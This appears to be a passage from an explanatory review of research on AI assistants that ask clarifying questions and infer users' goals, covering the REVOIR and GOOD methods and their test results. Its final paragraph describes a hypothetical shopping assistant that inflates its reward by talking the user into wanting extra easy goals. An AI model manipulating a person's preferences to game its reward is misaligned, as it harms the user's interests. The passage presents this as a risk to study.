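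Now suppose she can correct a wrong answer, which also subtracts 0.1 from the value. The assistant should answer without asking, because she will need to correct it only 30% of the time. Answering has an expected value of $1 - 0.3(0.1) = 0.97$, compared with 0.9 for asking. This reasoning would not apply to an action that she cannot undo, such as deleting a file.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions, with a language model playing the user. It answered more accurately than assistants that reasoned step by step without tracking a belief. When the assistant's answer ended the conversation, methods that tried to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a test on a smaller model where the user could correct answers, only REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total. Ordinary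 reasoning models did not ask more when given more time to think, and above a low level of effort they asked for very little clarification.

In another test, an assistant had to prepare meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, while a model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. For this test, REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, so it couldn't make a pie crust first and ask about the filling later.

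Looking only one step ahead can also make an assistant too reluctant to ask questions. Suppose a user wants one of four dishes, with equal probability. The right dish is worth 1, and a safe alternative is worth 0.6 to everyone. Each question halves the possibilities and subtracts 0.1 from the total. After one question, the assistant would still do best to serve the safe dish, for a total of 0.5. Serving it immediately gives 0.6, so the assistant would not ask, even though two questions would identify the right dish, for a total of 0.8. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave longer planning and tests with real users to future work.

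### Goals that change along the way

REVOIR assumes that the user knows what she wants from the start. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue that people often work out their goals as they talk. Someone who asks for cake ingredients may later decide on a vanilla cake for 12, and then remember it can't contain dairy. Ma and colleagues therefore replace the fixed $\theta$ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. They call the result an open-universe assistance game and define its reward as the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied.

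Their assistant, GOOD, has a language model propose sets of goals, remove unlikely ones and rank the rest. In one version, the model compares the sets in pairs, as in a tournament, and GOOD keeps those that win most often. The paper does not claim that this finds the best policy or converges to the right goals. In tests on shopping, household robotics and coding with simulated users, at least one version of GOOD did as well as or better than assistants that worked only from the conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost.

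A separate test suggests that proposing the right goal is harder than recognising it. Ma and colleagues turned 30 multiple-choice questions into lists of candidate goals. When the right answer was always on the list, pairwise comparison found it every time, while asking a language model directly found it 56–63% of the time. When the model had to propose the candidates itself, every method was right only about a third of the time. Failing to propose the right goal is the language-model equivalent of using a prior that leaves it out.

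Letting goals change can also give the assistant an incentive to influence them. In an open-universe game, unlike the 2016 game, the assistant can change what the human wants, and it earns more reward if she has more goals that are easy to satisfy. A shopping assistant that maximised this reward might talk her into wanting candles, balloons and paper plates, because each would count as another goal achieved. GOOD has no such incentive because it doesn't optimise the reward directly, but an assistant trained to do so would.
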